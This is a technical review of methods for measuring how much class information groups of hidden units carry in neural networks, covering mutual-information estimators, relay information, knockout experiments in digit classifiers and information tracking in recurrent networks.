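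They fitted the Gaussians on one set of words, chose the units by their loss on a second, and measured the information on a third. They left out property values with fewer than 100 word types in any set. For comparison, they probed fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. Its best two dimensions carried on average 31% of the maximum information, about twice as much as BERT's best two. About ten dimensions were enough for most properties in fastText, compared with around 35 in BERT. At 50 dimensions, the gap between the models had shrunk to 5 percentage points.

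The method's weakness is its Gaussian assumption. In many cases the estimate fell as units were added beyond a certain number, which true information cannot do. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) attributes the falls to units that a Gaussian describes badly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore assigned each group the highest estimate for any subset of its units. This is reasonable for a lower bound, but taking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance. Saturated tanh units, whose activities cluster near −1 and 1, would fit a Gaussian particularly badly.

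### Neural estimators and the ln N limit

Neural estimators are designed for cases where both variables are wide, such as two groups of units. They train a network T, called the critic, to give high scores to pairs from the same image and low scores to shuffled pairs. One such estimator, MINE, relies on the inequality

I(A;B) ≥ E[T] − ln E′[e^T],

where E averages over true pairs and E′ over shuffled ones. The exponential is the difficulty, because rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and a sample may not include any.

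This problem does not arise for a class label. Let the critic be T = ln [q(c|y)/p(c)], where q comes from a classifier. For any y, the average of q(c|y)/p(c) over independently drawn labels is the sum of the classifier's probabilities, which is 1. The second term is therefore ln 1 = 0. The first is H(C) − L, the classifier bound in nats, so a separate critic adds nothing to a good classifier.

McAllester and Stratos prove that no estimator can certify large amounts of information without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method computes a lower bound from N samples, and the bound holds with 99% probability for every distribution. With at least 96% probability, the bound is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. If the method is given the joint distribution and only has to sample the two variables separately, the limit is ln N.

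The proof compares a population that has an enormous number of rare items with one where those items are replaced by a set whose size is proportional to N². A sample of N items from either population will almost never contain the same rare item twice, so the method cannot tell the populations apart. It has to allow for the second population, whose entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant.

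This matters little for ten numerals. With 60,000 images, ln N is 11 nats, or 15.9 bits, and the label has only 3.32 bits of entropy. More importantly, the obstacle is proving that an entropy is large, and H(C) is known here from the class frequencies. The only unknown is H(C|Y_S), and a classifier's loss bounds it from above. McAllester and Stratos show that a held-out loss has a guaranteed interval of

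± F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

where F is the largest possible loss on one image and δ is the chance of error. In the example with five units, F is 5.64 bits and N is 10,000, so the 95% interval is ±0.077 bits. If a tenth of all images are 3s, the group therefore has at least 0.469 − 0.226 − 0.077 = 0.166 bits, whatever the distribution of the activities.

### Recent benchmarks

Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol for neural estimators extrapolates from subsets of the data to an infinite sample, and reports failure if the estimates do not follow a straight line. Training stops when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but the reported value is the estimate on the training data at that point, so it is not a lower bound.

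For two 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits through ten underlying dimensions, 256 samples gave a nearly exact estimate. With 100 underlying dimensions, the estimate captured only part of the information even with 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed depends on the number of underlying dimensions, not on how many numbers describe each sample.

A test with MNIST is closer to the present problem. Each pair contained two images of the same digit, one rotated and rescaled and the other covered with noise, so they shared only the label's 3.32 bits. The estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, the method would underestimate. For two 50-dimensional Gaussian variables sharing 1.62 nats, the protocol gave 1.60 ± 0.03 nats from 10,000 samples, while the standard estimator InfoNCE gave 1.40.

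Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion-based estimators and found that none was best overall. For pairs of single numbers with true information between 0 and 10, the average error of a small InfoNCE network fell from 2.70 with 100 samples to 1.17 with 1,000, and hardly changed with more. Critic-based estimates fall short when the true information is high, but they remained accurate with as few as 500 samples when it was low, as it always is for ten classes. Diffusion-based methods performed best at high values but required the most data and tended to overestimate.

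The estimator should also match the type of data. In the benchmark, KSG, a nearest-neighbour method for two continuous variables, had an average error of 2.23 when one variable was discrete, compared with 1.09 to 1.95 in the other tests. Ross's version is the better choice for a class label because the label is discrete.

### A procedure for one class and one group

For the numeral 3 and a chosen group of hidden units, the following steps combine these results.

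1. Split the images. With 60,000 labelled images, use 40,000 to fit classifiers, 10,000 to choose the group and the classifier's settings, and the last 10,000 only for the final measurement. If the result should describe new handwriting, keep all of these images out of the network's own training.

2. Fit a linear classifier and a more flexible one to the group's activities. Limit their probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so that no single image can dominate the loss. Report H(Z₃) − L for both, together with the maximum of 0.469 bits. For groups of up to about five units, Ross's estimator is a useful check, or Gao and colleagues' if the units are ReLUs.

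3. For relay information, fit one classifier to the remainder and another to the remainder plus the network's yes/no decision. Report the difference between their losses as an estimate, and the loss for the remainder as an upper bound.

4. Test against chance. For particular information, shuffle the labels and repeat everything, including the search for the group. For relay information, give each image a new label drawn at random from the probabilities of the remainder's classifier, then refit both classifiers. The new labels depend only on the remainder, so any relay information that still appears is an artefact. This test is only as good as the classifier that supplies the probabilities.

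5. Calculate an interval by resampling the 10,000 final images with replacement and recomputing both the entropy and the loss each time. When comparing two classifiers, use the same resampled images for both. For the five-unit example, this gives 0.243 ± 0.018 bits, much narrower than the guaranteed interval but only approximate. It covers the choice of test images, so refit the classifiers on different splits to see how much the fitting contributes. The interval describes the lower bound, and the true information may lie well above it.

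## Do the measured groups matter? Knockout experiments

If a network uses the class information in a group of hidden units, disabling those units should cause errors. A knockout, or ablation, tests this by holding the chosen units' activities constant, running labelled images through the otherwise unchanged network, and counting the additional mistakes.

### What to put in a unit's place

Hintze and Adami set a unit's activity to zero. A zero adds nothing to the sums that the output units compute, so this has the same effect as deleting the unit along with its weights. They decided against random values, which would still travel through the network and disturb the outputs, and against other constants. If a unit has activity 1 for every image, fixing it at 1 changes nothing, while fixing it at −1 may change many decisions.

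Setting a unit to zero has a similar problem. A unit that is always at 1 carries no information, but the output units depend on its constant contribution, so removing that contribution can cause errors. Replacing the unit's activity with its average would cause no errors. Amjad and colleagues point out that fixing a unit at any constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the constant terms in the next layer's sums.

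The choice of value can even determine whether a unit appears to matter. In the layer of ten detectors, one per numeral, let each detector have activity 1 for its own numeral and −1 for the rest, and feed only the output unit for its numeral, with a weight of 1. If we fix the detector for 3 at −1, an image of a 3 leaves all ten outputs equal, so the network can't choose between them. If we fix it at zero, the network still classifies every image correctly, because the output for 3 is 0, which is higher than the other nine when the image is a 3 and lower than the correct output when it is any other numeral. But if the detectors' "off" value is 0 instead of −1, as with ReLU units, fixing the detector at zero switches it off, and the network fails on every 3. The detector's particular relay information is zero in both cases.

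Neither the mean nor zero consistently does less damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that replacing units with their means did more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zero did less damage in their ReLU networks trained with dropout, but the mean sometimes did less in networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

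A third option is to add noise. Morcos and colleagues added it to every unit in proportion to how much that unit normally varies. The scaling matters because a unit that hardly varies, and so carries almost no information, can still have large outgoing weights. Unscaled noise in such a unit would disturb the outputs and make the unit look important.

### Means that contain the answer

To test whether a small group is sufficient, a researcher keeps that group and replaces every other unit. Using means as the replacements requires particular care in this test. If the test images are all 3s and each unit's mean is taken over those same images, the replaced units will have values typical of a 3, and the network will probably output "3" whichever units the researcher kept.

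Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found this leak in a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 types of connection between cells. A greedy search looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's response to at least six of eight moving patterns. When the search replaced the current through every other connection with that connection's average on the same pattern, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the model's output, so most could not have passed on any information about the pattern. When the search set the other connections to zero, it never succeeded within 60 connections in any of the ten models.

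To remedy the leak, Dhawan takes the averages from patterns that move in other directions. For digits, averages over all ten numerals would work. The leak had less effect on rankings of single connections. For the response to a moving grating, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same with either kind of average.

### Carrying information and being used

Trained networks can hold information that has no effect on their decisions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects and represent each image patch as a vector, called a token. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that covered objects, but swapping in tokens from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A token can affect the answer without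 revealing the count if its contents only indicate the count in combination with other tokens, as in XOR, or if it carries an intermediate signal.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Linear probes could read many of the task variables, but removing the corresponding directions from the activities had weak effects, or effects no larger than removing random directions. The apparent damage also depended on how it was measured. Zeroing one of the model's two internal states hardly changed the share of correct symbols in the maze solutions, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points.

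Removing more units does not always change the output more. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features from a language model that judged statements true or false under a deceptive prompt. The effect grew until about 96 features had been removed, then shrank, because the later features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. The study also found that a feature's alignment with a probe does not by itself predict whether removing the feature will change the answer.

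Influence can also be measured without reference to any class. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) set all the units of a layer to independent random values and computed the mutual information between those values and the next layer's activities, which they call effective information. Since the experimenter supplies the randomness, all of this information must come from the influence of one layer on the next. A unit with no outgoing weights would have zero effective information. For a single connection between tanh units, effective information is highest at a weight of about 1.3. Larger weights push the receiving unit to the ends of its range, where it no longer responds to most changes. However, effective information does not show which class the influence concerns, so it can't identify the units for 3.

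When units are redundant, the damage from a knockout also depends on how the next layer combines them. Suppose two on/off units both equal the class, and the network outputs 1 when their sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, knocking out either unit causes no errors. If it is 1.5, knocking out either unit makes the network always output 0, which is wrong for half the images when the classes are equally common. Every information value in the layer is the same for both thresholds.

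### A network with known carriers

Hintze and Adami's control, the composite network, joins ten two-unit subnetworks, one per numeral. Each output unit receives input only from its own pair of hidden units, so 180 of the 200 output weights are zero.

They trained the subnetworks to 98% accuracy and the full network, which learned all ten numerals at once, to 96% (the methods section gives a target of 95%). These accuracies are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. If the 98% counts all images equally, a subnetwork that always answered "no" would reach 90%. If half of the 2% of errors are missed 3s and half are false alarms, the subnetwork for 3s misses one 3 in ten, and its answer carries about 0.34 bits about whether the image is a 3, compared with about 0.41 bits for the full network under similar assumptions. The subnetworks may therefore recognise their numerals less reliably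 than the full network does, although choosing the highest of the ten outputs could correct some of their mistakes.

Importance and essentiality both recovered the known pairs. Essentiality worked because the groups are so small that removing either unit loses a lot of information. The one clear outlier, unit 16, seemed important for the numeral 1, although by construction it has no connection to the output unit for 1. It can affect the recognition of 1s only by making another numeral's output win or lose, so its high importance reflects information that the output unit for 1 does not use. Hintze and Adami had expected some of this, since units trained on one numeral may also respond to others of similar shape.

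In the full network, information about each numeral was spread over many units, and most units carried information about several numerals. Hintze and Adami describe this information as "distributed haphazardly across the network" and conclude that any modules would overlap heavily. They attribute this to backpropagation, the standard training method, which adjusts all the weights for every task.

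The control makes recovery easy, because each output depends on its own two units and the layer has no planted copies or XOR pairs. The control shows that the search can find separate groups when they exist, but it does not test cases where the versions of the measure disagree.

### The regression

Hintze and Adami then tested whether knocking out a group does more damage if the group has more relay information. There is good theoretical reason to expect this. After the knockout, the network can use only the other units, and if the intact network is always right, relay information is the class information that those units lack. Relay information therefore gives the loss for an ideal decoder that could adapt to the missing units.

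For each numeral i, they fitted a linear regression of the form

K = a + b · |Y_R| + c · I_R(i),

where K is the damage from knocking out the group and |Y_R| is the number of units in it. They included size because larger groups tend to have more relay information and also do more damage when removed. The regressions explained at least 75% of the variance in K for the composite network (r² > 0.75) and at least 45% for the full network (r² > 0.45). Hintze and Adami conclude that relay information has a significantly stronger influence than group size. They attribute the weaker fit in the full network to the wider spread of its information.

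The relation is probably real, but the regression is weaker evidence for it than these figures suggest. Its r² measures how well group size and relay information together predict K, yet Hintze and Adami credit it to relay information. If knocking out each unit added the same damage, K would be proportional to group size and r² would be 1, whatever the relay information. A better test would measure how much r² rises when relay information is added to a regression that already includes size.

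Comparing the two coefficients doesn't settle this either, unless they are standardised, which the paper does not mention. One is damage per unit and the other damage per bit, and a group can have up to 20 units but at most 0.469 bits. If accuracy fell by 2 percentage points per unit and 85 points per bit, the second coefficient would be over 40 times larger, yet each predictor would account for a drop of about 40 points over its full range.

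The paper also reports an F statistic above 150,000, which would be overwhelming if the observations were independent, but they are overlapping subsets of the same 20 units. Two groups of ten share five units on average, and every group differs from 20 others by only one unit. The results describe only one trained network of each kind, so the sample is small despite the million subsets. Hintze and Adami mention that other networks gave slightly different training outcomes, but show no data for them.

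If the regression covers all subsets, medium-sized groups dominate it, since 74% of subsets have between 8 and 12 units. A good overall fit is therefore only weak evidence of a good fit for groups of two or three, the sizes that researchers looking for modules hope to find. Downward bias also affects the relay information of small groups most, so part of the relation between relay information and group size comes from estimation bias.

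Finally, the regression includes no competing measure. Plain particular information, I(Z_i;Y_R), might predict the damage just as well, so the experiment cannot show that conditioning on the remainder helps. A better test would compare groups of the same size, estimate their information and their damage on separate images, and repeat this over many trained networks and more than one task.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

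The debate over whether informative units are important units is older than relay information. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues studied class selectivity, which they defined as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is a unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most on average, and μ_rest is its mean activity over all the other classes. A ReLU unit that is active only for 3s scores 1, and one with the same mean activity for every class scores 0.

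Morcos and colleagues knocked out units one at a time and compared the increase in the loss on test images with each unit's selectivity. In a network for MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. Many highly selective units had hardly any effect on the loss when removed. A unit's mutual information with the class label was also generally a poor predictor of its importance, although the two seemed somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. They suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and warned that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

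These experiments measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured it for each class separately. One of their networks, AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Knocking out that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, those two drops together lower the overall figure by 0.1 points.

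In the layer that contained the bed unit, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed individually. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduces overall accuracy less than removing other units, but found that it reduces accuracy on the worst-affected class more. This supports measuring information one class at a time. However, a unit's largest drop is partly due to chance, because it is the worst of 365 results, each based on 200 images.

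They also removed groups of units, building each group one unit at a time by adding the unit whose removal hurt a chosen class most. A class lost about 28 points on average with five units removed and more than 40 with ten, while removing random groups did almost nothing. Here too, some of the contrast may come from selection, since only the non-random groups were chosen for the damage they do. But a difference this large is unlikely to be mostly chance, and it shows that a few units can be crucial to one class in a network where no single unit matters much overall.

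*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some for none.

### Within a layer and across layers

Amjad and colleagues explained another part of the disagreement. They ranked units by entropy, by mutual information with the label, and by KL selectivity, which is the unit's largest surprise over all classes. A unit's surprise for a class is high if it responds to that class differently than to images in general, so KL selectivity favours units that specialise in one class. A unit that fires only for 3s has a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits but a mutual information of just 0.469 bits, while a unit that fires for odd numerals scores 1 bit on both. An appendix also defines "labeled mutual information", which is a unit's largest particular information over all classes, but the knockout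 experiments do not use it.

The networks for MNIST and for pictures of clothing had two hidden layers of 100 units, and those for CIFAR-10 had four layers of 250 or 500. Amjad and colleagues trained 35 to 50 networks for each setting. They removed units cumulatively, starting with the highest or lowest scores, and compared the errors with those from removing units in random order. Removing a single unit would have shown little, because wide layers are so redundant.

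When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random. The difference was severe in networks trained with dropout. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues. But when each layer was ranked separately, removing the most informative units usually did the most harm.

The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or changes direction when the groups are combined. Suppose two first-layer units carry 0.1 and 0.3 bits, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 3 and 5 points, respectively. Two second-layer units carry 0.7 and 0.9 bits, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 1 point. The more informative unit matters more within each layer, but the second-layer units matter less than the first-layer units despite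 carrying more information. In the real networks, first-layer units have general features that are individually uninformative about the class, but the second layer depends on them. Second-layer units are individually informative, but many of them can replace each other. Removing units from the whole network in order from least to most informative therefore removes most of the first layer first.

The result within layers held for ReLU networks, but the relation was very weak for sigmoid units and unclear for networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activities during training. The second layer of the clothing network was also an exception, because removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity there was worse than removing units at random.

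Redundancy also limits what the rankings mean. The CIFAR-10 network kept classifying until about 250 of the top-ranked units in its fourth layer were removed, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. High scores thus identified units that could support classification, but the network could classify without most of them.

Amjad and colleagues describe three ways their measures can fail. If one class is especially easy to recognise, every unit may reach its highest surprise for that class, so keeping the units with the highest KL selectivity could preserve that class and lose the others. They suggest using the full list of surprises instead of the maximum, so that every class is represented among the units kept. The other two cases are COPY and XOR, where mutual information overrates dispensable units and misses necessary ones. For these, they suggest splitting the layer's information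 into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

Knockouts test a trained network that developed with the unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Selectivity considered harmful* that knockouts therefore cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. The alternative, which *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also describes, is to penalise selectivity during training and see what the network can do without it. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selective units are important for learning during the first passes through the data.

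### Predicting the damage from one unit

The closest recent test of relay information comes from a group that does not use the term. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define a unit's vulnerability as the class information it adds to all the other units of its layer, divided by the whole-layer information:

v_n = I(C;Y_n|all other units) / I(C;Y).

In a network that is always right, the numerator is the relay information of a group with one member.

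The knockout experiments used ten networks trained on MNIST to an average test accuracy of 95.5%. Each network had three hidden layers of five units, and each unit had eight possible levels of activity. The researchers set each of the 150 hidden units to zero, one at a time. The rank correlation between a unit's vulnerability and the resulting loss of test accuracy was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers, and 0.72 over all of them. Standard measures of importance, such as the size of a unit's weights, mostly failed to predict this loss for the same units.

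This avoids several weaknesses of Hintze and Adami's regression. Every group has one unit, so size cannot explain the result, and the units come from ten networks. The correlation also holds when the layers are combined, whereas mutual information failed in that case for Amjad and colleagues. That makes sense, because vulnerability already discounts whatever the rest of the layer can supply. But the layers are tiny, and the task is again MNIST. Five units with eight levels each have 32,768 possible codewords, so the information estimates may be somewhat too high even in layers this small.

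Theory explains why the correlation is positive and why it isn't perfect. Fano's inequality states that a decoder for K classes with error rate P must satisfy

H(C|what the decoder reads) ≤ H(P) + P log₂ (K − 1),

where H(P) is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability P. Suppose a layer determines the numeral completely, and losing one unit leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Then even the best decoder for the remaining units must be wrong at least 5.8% of the time. The network may do much worse, because its weights stay the same and may not make use of copies elsewhere in the layer. High vulnerability therefore guarantees damage, but low vulnerability does not guarantee safety.

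Training can close this gap. When Gutknecht and colleagues silenced one random unit of a layer at every training step, the layer's vulnerability fell by about two orders of magnitude, with almost no change in accuracy. Knocking out a unit in a layer trained this way reduced test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

Measuring single units can still mislead about a group. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a layer of three units in which any two determine the class but one alone gives no information about it. Each unit therefore has zero vulnerability, but knocking out any two removes all the layer's information about the class.

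### Groups in larger and less familiar networks

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) used a control with more varied roles than the composite network. It was built with known critical units, redundant pairs, replaceable units and pairs that only work together. A model fitted to knockout results recovered the first three kinds, but did not reliably recover the pairs that only work together. Increasing the number of pair knockouts from 4 to 56 raised the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of untried knockouts from 0.63 to 0.88.

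In large networks, the most active units are often not the ones that matter for a task. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) disabled 28 units of a language model, about 0.006% of the total. It scored each unit's impact on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and on random text. Disabling the units with the largest difference between the two scores reduced performance by 17.8%. Disabling the units with the highest average impact, or randomly chosen units, had a negligible effect. Comparing a target with everything else in this way resembles particular information, although the score is not measured in bits.

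Disabling selective units can affect classes other than the ones they respond to. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for class-specific units in an audio model with 36,864 units. They measured how often each unit was active for each class and selected units whose activity was concentrated in a few classes. Setting 22 units shared by angry and happy speech to zero reduced accuracy for both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. In music, they report that disabling 26 units shared by classical and jazz improved results for country and pop, and they suggest that the model had relied too heavily on those units. Disabling equal numbers of random units had smaller, more scattered effects on the emotions and no effect on the music. The selected units therefore influenced the model's decisions in both tasks, but in music their selectivity did not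 predict which classes would be affected.

A feature can also be spread across more units than a researcher would think to remove. In a language model with layers built from fuzzy logic, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) identified a unit that distinguishes grammatical words, such as "the", from words with content. Disabling this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The study then removed the direction in the layer's output that corresponds to the distinction, which deletes the feature from all the units that carry it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Knocking out only the one unit would have suggested that the model barely uses the distinction.

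## Following information through time in recurrent networks

The digit classifier handles each image in a single pass. A recurrent network receives its input in steps and feeds its hidden state back into itself. In a plain recurrent network, the state after step t is

Y_t = tanh(W Y_{t−1} + U x_t + b),

where x_t is the current input, W and U are weights, and b is a constant for each unit. The state can therefore hold traces of every earlier input. Hintze and Adami left such networks for future work, and Hintze and colleagues took them up in 2025.

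### When the channel picture still applies

Relay information requires an input label, an output decision, and a layer that all the class information must pass through. Hintze and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of applying it to recurrent networks with a network that receives −1, 0 or 1 at each step and tracks the running sum. The network's state depends on the whole history, so the current input and current output can't be treated as the two ends of a channel. But if the network only has to report at the end whether the total is positive, the label is a property of the whole sequence and can be compared with a single decision.

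How much information the hidden state carries about the class depends on when the analyst measures it. Suppose a sequence has three inputs, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is the sign of their sum, which the network always reports correctly. If the network's state is the running sum, it carries 0.19 bits about the class after the first input, 0.5 bits after the second and the full bit after the third. The 0.81 bits missing after the first input reach the decision through later inputs, so they don't pass through Y₁, the state after the first input.

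After the last relevant input arrives, the state is the only remaining source of class information. With exact activities, I(C;Ĉ|Y_t) is then zero, as in the digit network, and it stays zero at later steps if the new inputs are unrelated to the class. Relay information applies from that point on.

### The networks and the tasks

Hintze and colleagues compared plain recurrent networks with two gated designs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) gives each unit a second number, the cell state, and learned gates control how much of it the unit erases, how much it adds and how much it passes on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) uses gates to mix each unit's old activity with a new value, without a separate cell state. Both designs largely fix a weakness of plain networks, whose training signal can shrink or explode as it passes back through many time steps.

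Each network had 12 recurrent units and three outputs, one for each yes/no concept. In the memory task, the network monitored three sensors and later reported whether each had deviated upwards or downwards from a mean. In the block task, a block moved past a camera, and the network later reported its direction, size and brightness. The block task was harder because the network had to combine readings from several sensors and time steps. Both tasks were synthetic, although the paper's abstract mentions real-world data.

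Blank inputs separated the last relevant input from the answer. The delay was 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps, or varied randomly between 1 and 5 from one sequence to the next. There were 20 networks for each combination of design, task and delay, 720 in total. Training stopped at 98% accuracy or after 2,000 passes through the data. Hintze and colleagues replaced any network that had not reached 98% by then, but do not report how many they discarded.

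### One table per time step

At each time step, they ran the greedy search separately for each concept. A unit's score is again the total loss up to and including its removal. The scores for three concepts fill a table with three rows and 12 columns. Comparing the tables from successive time steps shows whether units keep their high scores.

A search over 12 units takes 78 evaluations. An exhaustive search would evaluate only 4,095 groups, so it would also have been practical, at least for some of the networks. Hintze and colleagues relied instead on the comparison they had already made for the digit network.

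The network receives the three concepts of the memory task at steps 4, 7 and 10 of a 15-step sequence, so that the arrival of information can be observed. The measure has a different starting point for each concept. The table's first row is meaningful from step 4, because the later inputs concern only the other two concepts.

In the LSTM and the GRU, information about a concept took about three time steps to settle and then stayed in the same units. In the plain network, it kept moving from unit to unit. Across all the networks, the tables for different time steps were less correlated in plain networks than in gated ones, and the sets of units carrying a concept overlapped less between steps.

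This effect is much larger in the memory task than in the block task. In the block task, the average correlations plotted are all above 0.84, so even the plain networks kept most of the pattern from step to step.

The movement of information also depends on the delays used in training. Plain networks trained with random delays kept information in place much as the gated networks did, and the movement appeared when the delay was fixed. Hintze and colleagues' own comparison therefore shows a joint effect of architecture and training, although they call the movement characteristic of the plain architecture.

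The update rules suggest why. In a gated network, a unit can keep its old value if its gates block new input. A plain network recomputes every activity from all the others at each step, so a unit holds its value only if training finds weights that make it do so. A fixed delay puts little pressure on training to find them, since the outputs matter at only one step. With random delays, the same output weights have to work after one step and after five, which is easiest if the information stays in the same units. It doesn't have to, though, because a network could pass a bit back and forth between two units, keep the other at zero each time, and read their sum at any step.

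Training with random delays also helps a network handle delays it was not trained on. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* tested this with networks that had to remember a colour. In networks trained at one delay, the average error on the colour wheel rose from 16° to over 80° at new delays, where guessing would give 90°. In networks trained at variable delays, it rose from 8° to 36° for new delays within the training range and to 19° for delays outside it. The two sets also differed in noise and in when training stopped, so their starting errors are not comparable, but the difference in how much the error rose is large.

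### Is movement a fault?

Hintze and colleagues describe the information in plain networks as diffusing randomly, and suggest that this contributes to their weaker performance over long delays. Their experiment doesn't support either claim well. Every network they analysed was at least 98% accurate. A network with fixed output weights could hardly be that accurate if a bit ended up in different units on different trials, so the bit must take nearly the same route each time. They discarded the less accurate networks, which might have shown drift causing failure.

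Moving information between units can even protect a memory. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) compares a hidden state in which waves travel between units to a stack on which the network writes its inputs one after another. New inputs don't overwrite older ones because the older ones move along. A relay table of such a network would show the constant movement that its memory depends on.

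The result may also depend on training settings. Hintze and colleagues did not search over these settings and believe that doing so would not fundamentally change their findings, but other work gives reason for doubt. According to *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), Orhan and colleagues found that recurrent networks can hold a memory in steady or shifting activity, depending on the details of the task and training.

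Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained over 35,000 recurrent networks on tasks with a delay. In a simplified task, where the network had to delay its response, the units became active one after another. Two mechanisms produced these sequences. In one, the network's state drifts slowly past a line where it would almost stop, and in the other it follows a closed loop. The two look alike until the response ends, when the loop starts again and the slow drift settles into steady activity. The learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and the length of the delay influenced which mechanism appeared. Requiring the network to stay quiet for 30 milliseconds after its response made the loop much more common.

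The idea of information "moving between units" also depends on describing the state unit by unit. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) examined networks that had to repeat a series of inputs. The networks' stored variables were superposed in the activities of the units, and became easy to see only after a change of axes that made each new coordinate a weighted sum of units. Relay information is measured on single units and groups of units, so it does not include this change of axes. It would still correctly show which units someone would have to disable at a given moment, but that is narrower than showing how the network organises its memory.

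### Movement that the search could create

Some of the apparent movement of information between units could come from the scoring. Suppose two units both equal a concept throughout the delay, as in COPY. If the search uses plain subset information, the unit removed first scores 0 and the other scores 1 bit. Tiny differences in the estimates determine which unit is removed first, so the bit can seem to jump between units from one step to the next even though neither unit's activity has changed. With relay information as defined, the same problem can occur in XOR instead.

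This would explain the difference between the designs only if plain networks trained at a fixed delay had more near-ties than the others, which nobody has measured. A simple control would be to repeat the search at the same step with a fresh set of sequences. If the two tables differ as much as tables from different steps do, the movement is an artefact.

Sampling error adds to the problem. Twelve on/off units have 4,096 possible codewords. If the units were unrelated to a yes/no concept, the plug-in estimate of their information about it would be about 0.05 bits too high with 60,000 sequences and about 0.3 bits too high with 10,000. Hintze and colleagues do not state how many sequences they used.

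### Knockouts for one concept at a time

To test whether the identified units matter, they set groups of units to zero just after the last relevant input. They started with all 12 units and moved to smaller and smaller groups, always including the units with the highest scores for one concept. In all three designs and both tasks, accuracy fell more on that concept than on the other two. Accuracy on the other two also fell, as one would expect if the concepts share units.

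The comparison is better controlled than the regression for the digit network. The same knockout affects all three concepts, so the size of the group cannot explain why one is impaired more. However, the result for the full group of 12 is uninformative because knocking out every unit sets the network's whole state to zero. If it then receives only blank inputs, its output is the same for every sequence with the same remaining delay.

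A knockout at a single step also differs from one in the digit network, because the next update can restore the unit's value from the other units. If another unit holds a copy of the lost information, the network may recover it before it produces its output.

These experiments don't test the claim about movement. The memory-task knockouts used networks trained with random delays, and with that training information stays in the same units even in plain networks. A direct test would be to train a plain network at a fixed delay, find the units that carry a concept at one step, and disable them either at that step or two steps later. If the information has moved to other units by then, the later knockout should do less damage.

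### Clearer clusters from fewer units

Hintze and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the states vary most, to one plain network trained on the memory task. The states fell into eight clusters when plotted along the first two directions, one for each combination of the three remembered bits. They then removed units, starting with those that carried the least relay information about one concept, and repeated the analysis. They report that the two values of that concept separated more clearly than they did on average across 50 random removal orders.

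This is a useful way to plot one concept, but it is only modest evidence for the method because it comes from a single network and uses the same activities as the search. Removing units that mostly carry the other two concepts also removes much of the variation those concepts cause, so the remaining plot would tend to line up with the chosen concept. Hintze and colleagues measured the separation with three scores. The figure caption correctly says that a higher silhouette score means better clusters, but it reverses the other two scores. Better clusters have a lower Davies–Bouldin score and a higher Calinski–Harabasz score.

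### Several concepts in one unit

In all three designs, the information about a concept was spread over several units, and some units carried information about more than one concept. Hintze and colleagues found this by classifying each table entry as high or low and counting the high entries in each row and column. The count probably exaggerates the spread, because every score includes the losses from all the units removed earlier.

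One unit could hold two concepts at once. Its activity might be −1.0, −0.2, 0.2 or 1.0, with the sign showing whether the block is bright or dark and the distance from zero showing whether it is large or small. Rounding the activity to two values, split at zero, keeps the full bit about brightness but loses the full bit about size.

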